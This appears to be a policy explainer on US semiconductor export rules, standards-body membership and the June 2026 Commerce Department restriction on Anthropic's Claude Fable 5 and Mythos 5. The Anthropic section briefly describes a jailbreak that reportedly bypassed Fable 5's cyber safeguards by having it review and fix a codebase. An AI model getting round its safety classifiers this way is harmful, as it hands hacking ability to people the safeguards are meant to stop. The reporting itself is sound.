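BIS's first list of approved designers had 33 names. Most were American companies, such as Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Tesla, but the list also included MediaTek and Realtek of Taiwan, Sony of Japan and Infineon of Germany. The first list of approved packaging companies had 24 names, among them TSMC, Samsung and Amkor. BIS publishes both lists in the Export Administration Regulations, as supplements 6 and 7 to part 740, so a foundry can check a customer in minutes.

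A designer applies through the same procedure as a validated end user, so every member of the End-User Review Committee must agree. The designer describes its ownership, any business with governments or armed forces, and the performance and intended uses of each advanced chip it expects to design. It also agrees to visits by American officials. Packaging companies go through the same process. Companies with a head office or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country cannot apply, because BIS thinks they could be pressured to give foundries false information.

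For its first lists, the committee considered whether a company had a long history of buying advanced chips, and it applies the same factors to later applicants. A startup may have only a business plan to show instead of years of orders.

Like validated end-user status, approved status has no expiry date, but the committee can suspend or revoke it. A listed company must ask BIS to amend its entry if its name or control changes. A company the committee refuses can reapply.

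Authorized status was meant to let business continue while BIS vetted more companies. A designer qualifies without a vote if its head office is in Taiwan or a country in group A:1 or A:5 (mostly American allies) and it has no location or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. It must also agree to supply information for its foundry to pass on to BIS.

Every quarter, the foundry reports on each authorized designer and on the type and number of controlled or presumed-controlled chips it sold to that designer. It also submits a form with 21 yes-or-no questions about the designer. Some cover ownership and restricted-party lists, and others cover signs of a shell company, such as having no website, giving a freight forwarder as the final destination or paying more than the market price. The foundry has to investigate every "yes" before it goes ahead. A careful front company could avoid many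 of these signs by paying for a website and a proper office, but inventing a plausible business that needs thousands of large processors would be harder.

Automatic authorization was due to end on April 13, 2026. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to December 31, 2026, to give companies more time to apply and BIS more time to process applications. Companies apply by requesting an advisory opinion, and BIS estimated that the extension would bring 75 more requests and 20 more approved designers.

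After that date, a designer counts as authorized only if it has applied for approval, and its authorization ends 180 days after it applied. A company that applies on December 31, 2026 is covered until June 29, 2027. Read literally, the rule means that a company that applied in May 2026 and is still waiting loses its status on January 1, 2027, because its 180 days will already have passed. BIS is also unclear about late applicants. It states in its summary that applications "must be received by December 31, 2026", but the regulation itself seems to let a company apply later and still get its 180 days.

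### What the November 2026 rule closed

In the original rule, BIS asked who the designer was only if the foundry relied on the designer to attest to the chip's transistor count. If the foundry or an approved packaging company attested to the count, the designer could be anyone, even a Chinese company. The designer needed no approval from BIS, and the foundry did not have to submit the form or the quarterly reports.

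Since November 19, 2026, foundries and packaging companies have been unable to use these attestations for designers in places where advanced chips need a license. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), a report in a South Korean trade daily, lists these places as countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, plus five that BIS added in the same rule, including Malaysia. The change also applies to designers elsewhere whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places. Designers in group D countries where advanced chips don't need a license, such as Israel, are presumably unaffected.

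The table shows which routes are open to a designer whose office and ultimate parent are in the same country.

| Designer's country | Approved designer | Authorized designer | Transistor attestation before November 19, 2026 | Transistor attestation now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Can apply | Yes, with the time limits above | Yes | Yes |
| Malaysia | Can apply | No | Yes | No |
| China | Cannot apply | No | Yes | No |

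Chinese designers have therefore lost their only route. Xiaomi's XRing O1, a phone processor that TSMC makes, has 19 billion transistors, so an attestation could previously have cleared it. A foundry now appears to need a license to send such a chip to China, even though nobody would use it to train a frontier model.

### A Malaysian designer before and after

Kerian Micro, an invented company in Penang, designs a chip that inspects products on factory lines. The chip performs 25 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 200, about 4% of the main limit. TSMC makes the die in Taiwan, and ASE, an approved Taiwanese packaging company, packages it and ships it to Penang. The die measures 150 square millimeters:

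150 × 90 million = 13.5 billion

Before November 19, ASE could attest that the chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors and ship it without a license, so Kerian didn't have to deal with BIS.

ASE can still make the same attestation, but it no longer counts because Kerian is in Malaysia. Kerian can't become an authorized designer either, because Malaysia is in neither A:1 nor A:5. ASE must therefore treat the inspection chip as a data center chip and get a license to send it to Penang. An American company's design office in Penang could receive its chips without a license under the exclusion for US-headquartered groups, if the supplier meets the reporting requirements.

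Kerian could apply to become an approved designer. It should be eligible, because the regulation itself requires only that an applicant has designed chips or has credible plans to. In one passage of the 2025 rule, however, BIS describes applicants more narrowly, as designers that plan to make chips controlled under 3A090.a, and Kerian has no such plans. Kerian would also have to persuade four departments, and it can't show them a long record of buying advanced chips.

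It could also redesign the chip for an older process that the rule doesn't cover, but that would make the chip larger and less efficient. Or it could have ASE ship the chips straight to a customer in Germany, which would not require a license for that destination, though this wouldn't help with customers in Malaysia.

Other Malaysian designers may soon face this choice. Tan (2026) reports in *Malaysian chip designers eye new business through Japanese foundry Rapidus* that several have joined a network of companies around Rapidus, which is developing a 2-nanometer process. Any logic chip made with that process would fall under the presumption.

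### The case for and against the change

BIS justifies the change by saying it gives the government "critical oversight" of companies from certain countries that use advanced factories in third countries. The change is meant to stop a scheme in which Chinese investors set up a company in Southeast Asia, divide an AI processor into chips that are each below the transistor limit, and have a Korean or Taiwanese foundry make them. An accurate transistor count would not expose this, because each chip is below the limit. BIS can only catch it by finding out who the designer is and what it plans to do with the chips.

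This is a good argument for vetting designers who want large numbers of chips near the limit. It is weaker for a company like Kerian, whose chip is less than half the permitted size and has very little computing power. BIS could have lowered the transistor limit for designers in the affected countries, which would have left small chips alone. Or it could have kept the attestations and required the foundry to submit the 21-question form, which would have given BIS the designer's name without requiring a license for each product.

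Foundries and packaging companies could also lose business. 이 reports concern about the effect on Samsung's foundry and on South Korean packaging companies, which hold six of the 24 places on the approved list. The attestations mainly helped small and medium-sized designers without approved status, so the companies losing them are often the least able to pay for export lawyers. Some may turn to Chinese foundries, which would leave BIS with less oversight than before.

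The Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, sent BIS comments and questions on specific foundry provisions in March 2025, before the change (SIA 2025). Morrison Foerster now advises designers, foundries and packaging companies to consider raising their concerns with BIS, directly or through trade associations.

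## What does membership of a standards body give access to?

Kerian Micro, the fictional chip designer in Penang, could join an industry standards group far more easily than it could become an approved designer. It would sign a form and pay a fee, and no government department would vote on it. But joining wouldn't change its position under export law, so ASE would still need a license to send Kerian its own chips.

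A standard is a set of rules that lets products from different makers work together. An AMD processor can use memory from Samsung or SK Hynix because all three companies follow the same specification for the connection. JEDEC, an American trade body, publishes the main standards for computer memory, including the high-bandwidth memory in AI chips. The UALink Consortium, incorporated in October 2024, writes a standard for linking up to 1,024 AI processors so that they can read and write each other's memory. Its founders include AMD, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud company.

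### What members and outsiders get

Members mainly get early access to a standard and a say in what goes into it. In December 2025, JEDEC was working on SPHBM4, a version of high-bandwidth memory with 512 data signals instead of 2,048. Each signal would carry data four times as fast, so the total speed would stay the same, but chipmakers could mount the memory on a simpler base. Member companies could read the proposals before publication. JEDEC's president said of an earlier memory standard that members could already offer products, while other companies would have to wait for the design files.

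A head start is valuable because a chip can take years to design. It is also risky because JEDEC can change or reject a draft.

JEDEC gives each member company one vote per ballot, which the company shares with its subsidiaries. A non-member company can send a guest to a committee meeting if the chair agrees. Non-members can usually download published standards for free after registering, though JEDEC's *Register to Access Standards* mentions a fee for some.

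UALink sells two levels of membership. According to Bowman's *The Membership Advantage*, a Contributor pays $25,000 in the first year and $15,000 a year after that. Contributors join the working groups and see intermediate versions of the specification. An Adopter pays $5,000 in the first year and $3,000 a year after that, and gets early access to final versions but cannot join the working groups.

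Both levels include rights to the patents and other intellectual property needed to build UALink products, which outsiders don't get. Under UALink Consortium's *UALink 1.0 Specification* (2025), an outsider may use the document only for internal evaluation. If it builds a product anyway, it does so at its own risk and has to obtain any patent rights itself. Yet UALink Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions* says non-members are welcome to download the specification and develop products from it. The evaluation license for UCIe, a standard for connecting dies inside a chip package, has similar restrictions and only lets an individual read and review the specification. Anyone can read these "open" standards, but a company that wants to sell products based on them has good reason to join.

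UALink also lists compatibility tests among its members' benefits, but the consortium was still planning its testing programs when StorageNewsletter covered its second-generation specifications.

| | JEDEC members | JEDEC outsiders | UALink members | UALink outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published standard | Free | Mostly free | Yes, with early access | Free, for evaluation only |
| Drafts | Yes | No | Contributors only | No |
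| Influence on the text | One vote per company | None, though guests may attend | Contributors, through working groups | Can send comments |
| Right to build products | Depends on patent holders | Depends on patent holders | Yes, under the group's patent policy | No license from the group |

Neither group supplies its members with chips. A Chinese member of JEDEC can read the standard for high-bandwidth memory and vote on the next one, but its supplier still needs a license to ship the memory to China.

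A published standard can, however, help a company make a product it can't buy. Han and Li report in *CXMT, Huawei align on HBM3 ahead of China's 2026 AI memory leap* that the Chinese memory maker CXMT has delivered samples of HBM3, an older generation of high-bandwidth memory, to Huawei. The standard describes how the memory must respond to a processor. CXMT had to work out for itself how to manufacture the memory, the step that American controls on chipmaking equipment are meant to obstruct.

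### Which Chinese companies belong

In 2023, JEDEC had 69 member companies from mainland China, up from 62 a year earlier. They made up 19% of its members, and JEDEC expected their number to keep growing. One of its longest-serving representatives works for Montage Technology, a Shanghai company that designs memory chips.

Alibaba had joined the UALink Consortium's board by April 2025. In the consortium's *Innovating AI Infrastructures with UALink*, Alibaba's cloud division says it wants to help define the technology from a data center operator's point of view. The board seat lets Alibaba influence how future AI processors connect.

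UALink doesn't appear to vet applicants for security. The form in the UALink Consortium's *Participation Agreement* has fields for a company's address, contacts and billing details, but not for who owns it or whether it is on a restricted-party list. The consortium has to countersign, so it could turn an applicant away. Once a company joins, its membership renews every year as long as it pays and follows the rules.

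A company on the Entity List can still join an American-based technology group. In 2026 the PyTorch Foundation, which oversees widely used open-source AI software and is not a standards body, admitted the Chinese chip designer Cambricon, which is on the list. Huawei, which is also on the list, was already a member, according to the PyTorch Foundation's parent organization, the Linux Foundation.

### Huawei's exclusion in 2019

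BIS put Huawei and 68 of its foreign affiliates on the Entity List on May 16, 2019, according to White & Case's *US Designates Huawei to Entity List, Issues Temporary General License*. Sharing technical information can count as an export, so standards groups then had to ask whether an engineer needed a license to explain a circuit in front of Huawei's staff.

The next day, Huawei told JEDEC that it was suspending its own membership, according to a JEDEC statement reported by YugaTech. Huawei had little choice if it wanted to spare the other members legal trouble. On May 20, BIS issued a 90-day temporary license that allowed some dealings with Huawei, including work on standards for 5G mobile networks, but didn't cover memory cards or Wi-Fi.

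Over the following days, the Wi-Fi Alliance, which promotes Wi-Fi and certifies products, "temporarily restricted" Huawei's participation. The SD Association, which sets standards for memory cards, also changed Huawei's membership. Early reports said it had removed Huawei, but the association told the technology site Engadget that it had only "modified" the company's status to comply with the Commerce Department's order. Engadget's *Huawei's SD Association status was temporarily 'modified'* attributes Huawei's disappearance from the association's website to a technical issue.

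Huawei could still make phones with Wi-Fi and memory card slots but, according to ChannelNews' *Huawei Forced To Modify Membership*, it lost its say in future standards.

IEEE, a large US-based professional association of engineers, issued its own restrictions on May 22. It stopped Huawei's employees from editing its journals or reviewing papers for them, which angered many Chinese scientists.

Nearly all of this ended within two weeks. By the end of May, the SD Association and the Wi-Fi Alliance again listed Huawei as a member, and Huawei had returned to JEDEC. The Wi-Fi Alliance had given no explanation when Android Authority (2019) reported the change. IEEE reversed its decision on June 2, after the US government clarified that export controls didn't apply to its publishing, according to the South China Morning Post.

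In its new guidance, IEEE (2019) allowed employees of listed companies to review papers, speak at open conferences and order an IEEE sweatshirt. They could join technical email lists only if the lists were open or had a public archive. IEEE gave no guidance on private technical conversations and told members to ask their own lawyers. This was a problem for standards work because engineers often discuss drafts privately long before publication.

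### BIS's rules of 2020, 2022 and 2024

BIS extended the temporary license until August 2020. In June 2020, it issued a rule that let companies share certain low-level technology and software with Huawei and its listed affiliates in a standards organization.

The rule covered only Huawei, so an American engineer could still break the law by speaking in front of someone from another listed company. BIS later explained in its July 2024 rule that standards groups generally don't know which companies their participants work for (Federal Register, 2024). This is a real difficulty in groups that individuals can join, but it can't be true of JEDEC, whose members are companies. American companies stopped sharing information, and standards bodies began to see the United States as a poor place to hold meetings.

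In September 2022 BIS widened the permission to every organization listed under section 744.11, the main legal basis for the Entity List. But the permission didn't apply to the more than 400 organizations BIS had added under other provisions since June 2020, or to military end users who weren't on the list. One commenter expected its lawyers to keep it out of any meeting that a listed company might attend.

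In July 2024, BIS removed qualifying releases from the EAR altogether, instead of permitting releases to particular companies. For those releases, it no longer matters under the EAR whether the recipient works for Huawei, a Russian agency or a company that BIS lists later. The 2024 rule was interim, but the provision was still in BIS's text of the regulations in August 2026.

### The current test

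An American company can share technology or software without a license if the release meets three conditions:

- The release is for a "standards-related activity", which means developing, adopting or applying a standard. Revising a standard counts, and so does testing whether a product conforms to it.
- The technology or software is not on the Commerce Control List, or BIS controls it only for anti-terrorism reasons. Some encryption technology and software also qualifies, as do some items for spacecraft, which BIS added in October 2024.
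- The standard is already published, or the participants intend to publish it.

Suppose an engineer from an American memory company proposes a signal voltage at a JEDEC meeting attended by a Huawei employee. The engineer doesn't need a license if the information isn't on the control list and JEDEC plans to publish the standard. If the engineer then explains how the company's factory stacks layers of high-bandwidth memory, that probably fails the second condition. The provision doesn't cover giving the Huawei employee a sample chip, because it applies only to technology and software. Companies therefore have to tell their engineers in advance what they may discuss.

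Under the third condition, BIS counts a standard as published even if people have to become members and pay dues to read it, provided that any interested member of the public can do so. A specification that five companies developed in invitation-only meetings and kept to themselves wouldn't qualify.

### Should standards bodies exclude listed companies?

Excluding a company from a standards body denies it some know-how. A published standard contains the engineers' final choices, but people in the meetings also hear which alternatives failed and why. They can start designing products early and steer the standard toward technology they already own. BIS has acknowledged that rival governments coordinate and subsidize their companies' work in standards bodies. Chinese companies could form a substantial bloc in JEDEC if they voted together, since each company's vote counts as much as Samsung's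 or Intel's.

BIS nevertheless concluded that the danger of losing American influence "far outweighs" the risk of sharing low-level technology. If American companies stay away from a meeting, the others can write the standard without them, and the Americans may later have to redesign their products to fit it. An excluded company may also help create a competing standard. One commenter added that large listed companies find security flaws in hardware and software, and might stop reporting them to groups that had shut them out. Safety could also suffer in some fields, such as aviation, where the American and Russian authorities both take part in the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets air safety standards.

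The evidence for this conclusion is fairly limited. BIS cited nine public comments on its 2022 rule and discussions with industry and other agencies. Some of the commenters were standards organizations, which have an interest in keeping their members. BIS didn't estimate how many meetings American companies had missed or name a standard that had turned out worse for them.

Still, the Huawei case suggests that exclusion achieves little. Huawei kept using Wi-Fi and memory cards, and a company outside JEDEC can download most of its standards. An excluded company mainly loses early access to new standards and its vote on them, while American companies face the legal uncertainty even if they have no secrets to protect. BIS's compromise, which keeps export controls on the most sensitive technology and lets engineers discuss the rest, seems better than asking every standards group to screen its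 members.

### Membership, certification and security standards

A company can join a standards body without making anything that meets its standards. Certification is a separate step, in which someone tests a product and confirms that it conforms. The Wi-Fi Alliance, for example, lets members put its seal on products it has certified. Such a seal shows buyers that a router will work with a laptop, but BIS can't use it to find out who owns the company that made the router or who will use the router.

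Security standards are closer to what governments want to know because they cover matters such as who can enter a server room, how a company stores its passwords and what it does after a break-in. Some access programs require compliance with them. Data Center VEU, for example, asks applicants to follow relevant federal cybersecurity guidance. An operator can meet such a standard without belonging to the group that wrote it, and helping to write a standard does not guarantee that a company follows it.

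No government program is publicly known to treat membership of a standards body as evidence that a company can be trusted. Such membership isn't among the published criteria for validated end users or approved chip designers, although the End-User Review Committee can consider unlisted factors for validated end users.

The closest thing to access through membership is a provision in the rules for companies that receive subsidies under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that funds American chip factories. These rules restrict some technology licensing with foreign entities of concern, but according to CustomsMobile's *Technology licensing*, they don't count standards-related activity as technology licensing. A subsidized company can therefore work on a standard with a Chinese competitor, but the competitor's membership in the standards body doesn't allow the company to license manufacturing secrets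 to it.

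## Can export law decide who uses an AI model?

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law to restrict who could use two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes this as the first enforcement of export controls on access to a model. Customers of the developer, Anthropic, sent questions to the models over the internet and received answers, but did not receive copies of the models, so it is debatable whether anything was exported.

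### From release to shutdown

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic had earlier held back its Mythos model from wide release because of the model's hacking ability. On June 9 it released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards meant to block most hacking-related tasks. It released Mythos 5, which lacks some of those safeguards, to a limited group. A person close to Anthropic said the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

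Within days the government learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The warning reportedly came from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. But Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) cites a source familiar with Anthropic who said the company got 90 minutes to withdraw the model and had heard nothing before then about a national security threat.

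On June 12, Anthropic received an is-informed letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required Anthropic to get a license before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered foreign nationals living in the United States, even those who worked for Anthropic. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties.

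BIS had regularly sent such letters to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but those concerned particular customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. That evening Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

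### Why Americans lost access too

The letter did not forbid Americans to use Fable 5, but Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were American. An email address, a payment card and a network location don't show citizenship. A French student in Boston and an American classmate can look the same to an AI company. Even a passport wouldn't always show whether a user is a foreign person under the EAR, because a French citizen with permanent residency in the United States is not one.

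Business customers are harder still to sort. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out that people also reach a model through their employers' internal tools and through automated agents. Suppose an American insurer had built Fable 5 into its claims software. When an Indian engineer on a work visa in Ohio opened a claim, the software might send it to the model without identifying the engineer, so Anthropic would see only the insurer's account.

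Anthropic had one evening to comply, and each mistake could have brought a penalty. With several months' notice, it might have collected identity documents and made its business customers separate their staff. A ban on named customers, or on logins from particular countries, would have been much easier to apply. Anthropic already prohibited access from within China.

Rozenshtein warned that the letter could also hinder repairs to the safeguards, because a control covering Anthropic's foreign employees could exclude some of the researchers needed for the work.

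### The government's fears and Anthropic's objections

Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. Sacks said the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that officials thought Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos in their conversations.

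Anthropic could respond to a jailbreak by improving its safeguards, and to a risky partner by ending that partner's access. Neither problem obviously required it to stop serving other customers, such as a law office in Toronto.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix the code's flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, this had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic said government and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before release without finding a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking skills. It added that no developer can currently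 prevent every narrow jailbreak, so applying the same standard across the industry would stop nearly all new releases.

Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in saying this, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported its position in an open letter. The government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders can't tell whether the jailbreak was as minor as Anthropic said or as dangerous as Sacks said.

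Anthropic and the government were already in a dispute. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. According to Rozenshtein, officials reportedly did not plan similar controls on other models with comparable hacking ability. That makes the lack of published criteria more troubling, though it doesn't prove the letter was retaliation.

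On June 18, four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick for those criteria. They also asked whether Commerce had tested all models against the same standard and who could decide to restore access (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

### Partial release and withdrawal

On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, which lifted the license requirement on Mythos 5 for more than 100 American institutions named in an annex and for their foreign employees. Anthropic's foreign employees also regained access.

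A ban based on nationality thus became a list of approved employers. An Indian engineer at a listed bank could now use Mythos 5 without a license, but would have needed one after moving to an unlisted bank. This test is more workable because a bank knows who its employees are and can control what they do with the model.

The second letter left the controls on Fable 5 in place, although it was the more restricted version of the model. That makes sense if officials trusted the customers more than the safeguards. Only approved organizations would get Mythos 5, while Fable 5 would be open to anyone, so its safety depended much more on blocking dangerous requests. On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners at the government's request.

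Commerce withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reports that Anthropic added new classifiers, programs that screen requests, to block more cybersecurity tasks. Some ordinary coding requests would go to an older model, Opus 4.8, until Anthropic reduced false alarms. Anthropic also promised the government access to future models before release, information about jailbreaks and resources for joint research.

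Lutnick said BIS had evaluated the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. It wasn't clear which change had persuaded officials, so another developer that received a similar letter would not know whether it needed better classifiers, a list of approved customers or a promise of early access.

### The two powers cited in the letter

The first was section 744.22(b) of the EAR, part of BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*. It lets BIS tell a company that it needs a license for "specific exports, reexports, or transfers" if there is an unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use in certain countries, including China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, Venezuela, Iran and North Korea. A military-intelligence end user is an intelligence or reconnaissance organization of the armed forces, such as Russia's GRU.

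Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for finding such a risk, but sees no precedent for using this power to require a license for every foreign person in the world. Commerce could respond that diversion can pass through any country, since a GRU officer might log in with a stolen Portuguese account. But the same is true of most online products, so accepting that argument would leave the word "specific" in the regulation with very little meaning.

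The licensing procedure is also poorly suited to ordinary AI customers. BIS reviews applications under section 744.22 with a presumption of denial, and the applicant must provide everything it knows about the military-intelligence use or user. Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5, has employees in Canada. If Anthropic had applied for a license to serve them, it would presumably have had no such information to provide.

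The letter's second power came from the Export Control Reform Act, in section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used it before. As the statute's text on FindLaw shows, it works in two steps:

1. The president leads a process, involving Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and other agencies, to identify emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The agencies must consider what other countries are developing and whether controls would work or would harm American development. The process must include a period for public comment.
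2. The Secretary of Commerce controls the technologies identified in this way. The Secretary can do this with interim controls, which include telling a particular company that it needs a license.

The statute therefore expressly allows is-informed letters, but only at the second step. Fable 5 had been on the market for three days, which left no time for public comment, so Commerce would have to show that an earlier process had identified a broader category of technology that included the model. The four House members asked whether the department had followed the required process and, if not, why it thought it could skip that process.

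Section 4817 also forbids controls on technology described in a provision of an older sanctions law that protects "informational materials" such as publications. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says the EAR lack this limit, but one of the two powers cited in the letter includes it. Lawyers would still have to argue over whether an AI model or its answers count as informational materials. Legion raised that argument when it sued the government on June 23.

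In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. He said the State, Defense and Energy departments review license applications but don't have to approve is-informed letters (S&P Global, 2026). He said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". Asked whether BIS had done that analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of Commerce.

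Kessler's answer is persuasive for section 744.22(b), which mentions only BIS, but it doesn't address section 4817, which requires other departments to take part in the first step. Commerce could also act alone on two models with customers worldwide, even though it needs three other departments to agree to approve a single validated end user.

### Is a prompt and its answer an export?

An engineer at Kerian Micro, the invented chip designer in Penang, could get several different things from an American AI company:

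| What the engineer receives | Has the company exported anything? |
|---|---|
| A copy of the model's weights | Yes, the model itself |
| A controlled design manual | Yes, controlled technology |
| Help from a hosted model with an ordinary email | Probably not, under BIS's earlier opinions |
| A hosted model's answer containing controlled technical information | Arguably yes, but only the information in the answer |

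With the weights, the engineer could run the model on any suitable computer, and the American company could no longer prevent its use. A person who uses a hosted model doesn't receive the weights, and the company can close the account, block a request or change the safeguards at any time.

The main obstacle to treating hosted use as an export is the same set of BIS opinions that long left chip rentals unregulated. In the first, BIS (2009) wrote that a company renting out computing capacity did not have to ask about its customers' nationality. That case is an imperfect match for a chatbot, because those customers ran programs on their own data and the provider couldn't see what they were doing, whereas an AI company supplies the program that writes the answers.

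BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) is closer, because it concerned finished software that foreigners used on an American server. BIS found no export of software, but it added that "there may be export of technology in this context". An AI model's answer could count as an export of technology if it contained, for example, controlled instructions for making a missile part. Even then, the company would have exported the instructions, not the model.

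Rozenshtein considers whether the government could control answers on this basis. The EAR cover some equipment and software for cyberattacks, along with the information needed to develop or use them. A detailed answer telling the engineer in Penang how to build a controlled hacking tool could arguably be controlled technology, but a translation of the company's lease could not. To justify blocking both, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't reliably separate them, so the disagreement about the jailbreak also matters to the legal case. But according to Mayer Brown, the letter didn't identify any controlled item that the models would help someone develop, produce or use.

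The government's argument is weaker for foreigners inside the United States. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code, and according to Harvard Law Review, BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology alone is not a release. A Fable 5 user never sees the model's weights or code. But a deemed-export rule could plausibly cover Anthropic employees who work directly with the weights.

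Commerce might respond that users can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which means collecting huge numbers of its answers and training another model on them. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing this. Harvard Law Review compares distillation to reverse engineering. A skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, yet giving object code to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export. Distillation also takes far more than a few questions, so a rule to prevent it could target accounts that collect answers on a large scale without restricting the student in Boston.

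Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic might have relied on an exclusion for published software, since Fable 5 was widely available. But Anthropic had given users only access to the model, and the argument against the export theory assumes that they never receive the model itself. If that is so, it is hard to say that letting them use it amounts to publishing it.

Actions by Congress and BIS also suggest that BIS lacked clear authority. Mayer Brown reads the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January, as a sign that lawmakers thought BIS needed more power. Even in its November 2026 rule, BIS regulated the supply of chips, not each customer's use of them. Neither fact is conclusive, because Congress sometimes passes laws to confirm powers an agency already has, and BIS may have controlled chips because that was easier to enforce.

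On balance, existing export law gives the government a good basis for controlling transfers of unpublished weights and a possible basis for controlling particular dangerous answers. It gives much weaker support for deciding who may use a hosted model at all. Commerce withdrew its letter a week after Legion sued, before a court had ruled on the question.

The letter could still influence other developers. Kessler told Congress that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model, and that developers tempted to ignore the early-access process in Executive Order 14409 now know this. A company about to release a model may prefer to cooperate even if its lawyers expect to win in court, because a shutdown of two or three weeks could cost it more than the case is worth.

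### The control on model weights

When Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, the regulations already contained a control designed for AI models. BIS had created it in January 2025 as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, under classification 4E091. It required a license to send the weights of certain models anywhere in the world, according to a law firm's summary on JD Supra. The control applied to closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) trained with at least 10^26 operations.

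That is a very large number. If one chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, 10,000 chips perform 4 × 10^18, and the training takes:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^18) = 25 million seconds, or about 290 days

The control had large exceptions. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that the control did not apply to models with openly available weights, or to closed models weaker than the best open ones. BIS had little reason to restrict a closed model if anyone could download a better one. Companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could also send controlled weights abroad without applying for a license, except to countries under an arms embargo. BIS set strict security conditions for storing the most advanced American models' weights overseas.

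The control's legal status in June 2026 was confusing. Rozenshtein and Harvard Law Review describe the AI Diffusion Rule as already rescinded by then, but BIS had only stopped enforcing it. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision published a month before the Anthropic letter, found that the rule was still legally in effect.

The Commerce Department's regulations included a classification for model weights, but the department would have gained little by using it. It would have had to revive part of a rule it had publicly condemned, and the control would not have covered people who only sent prompts to Anthropic's servers.

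Companies that had sent controlled weights abroad also faced a risk, since the written rule remained even though BIS had promised not to enforce it. Pillsbury (2026) advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against the rule, because the government has five years to bring a case. Companies could argue that they had relied on BIS's promise.

BIS removed 4E091 in November 2026, so the EAR no longer has a general license requirement specifically for model weights. Unpublished weights held in the United States can still be subject to the EAR, including its controls on military and weapons uses, and BIS can still send a developer an is-informed letter about them.

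Mayer Brown suggests a more open alternative, in which BIS could publish the technical features of the models that worry it under 0Y521, a temporary classification for items it has not yet placed elsewhere on the control list. Developers would then know before a release whether their model was affected. BIS would still need to establish that letting someone use a hosted model counts as an export.

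## Who chooses the first users of a frontier model?

On June 2, 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The order invites developers of the most capable AI models to show them to the government before release. It also asks developers to work with federal officials to choose the first outside users, or "trusted partners". Developers can decline, but between late June and mid-September they sent lists of their customers to the White House, and officials told them which customers could have a model early.

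### What the order asks of developers

Trump had planned to sign a broader order in May. White House officials briefed AI labs, cloud providers and banks that month on a draft under which labs would share new models up to 90 days early, according to people who spoke to The Information. Those people said the arrangement was voluntary, while The Next Web called the draft's review period mandatory. Trump canceled the signing, planned for May 21, because he was concerned that the order might weaken America's lead in AI. The version he signed in June cut the period to 30 days.

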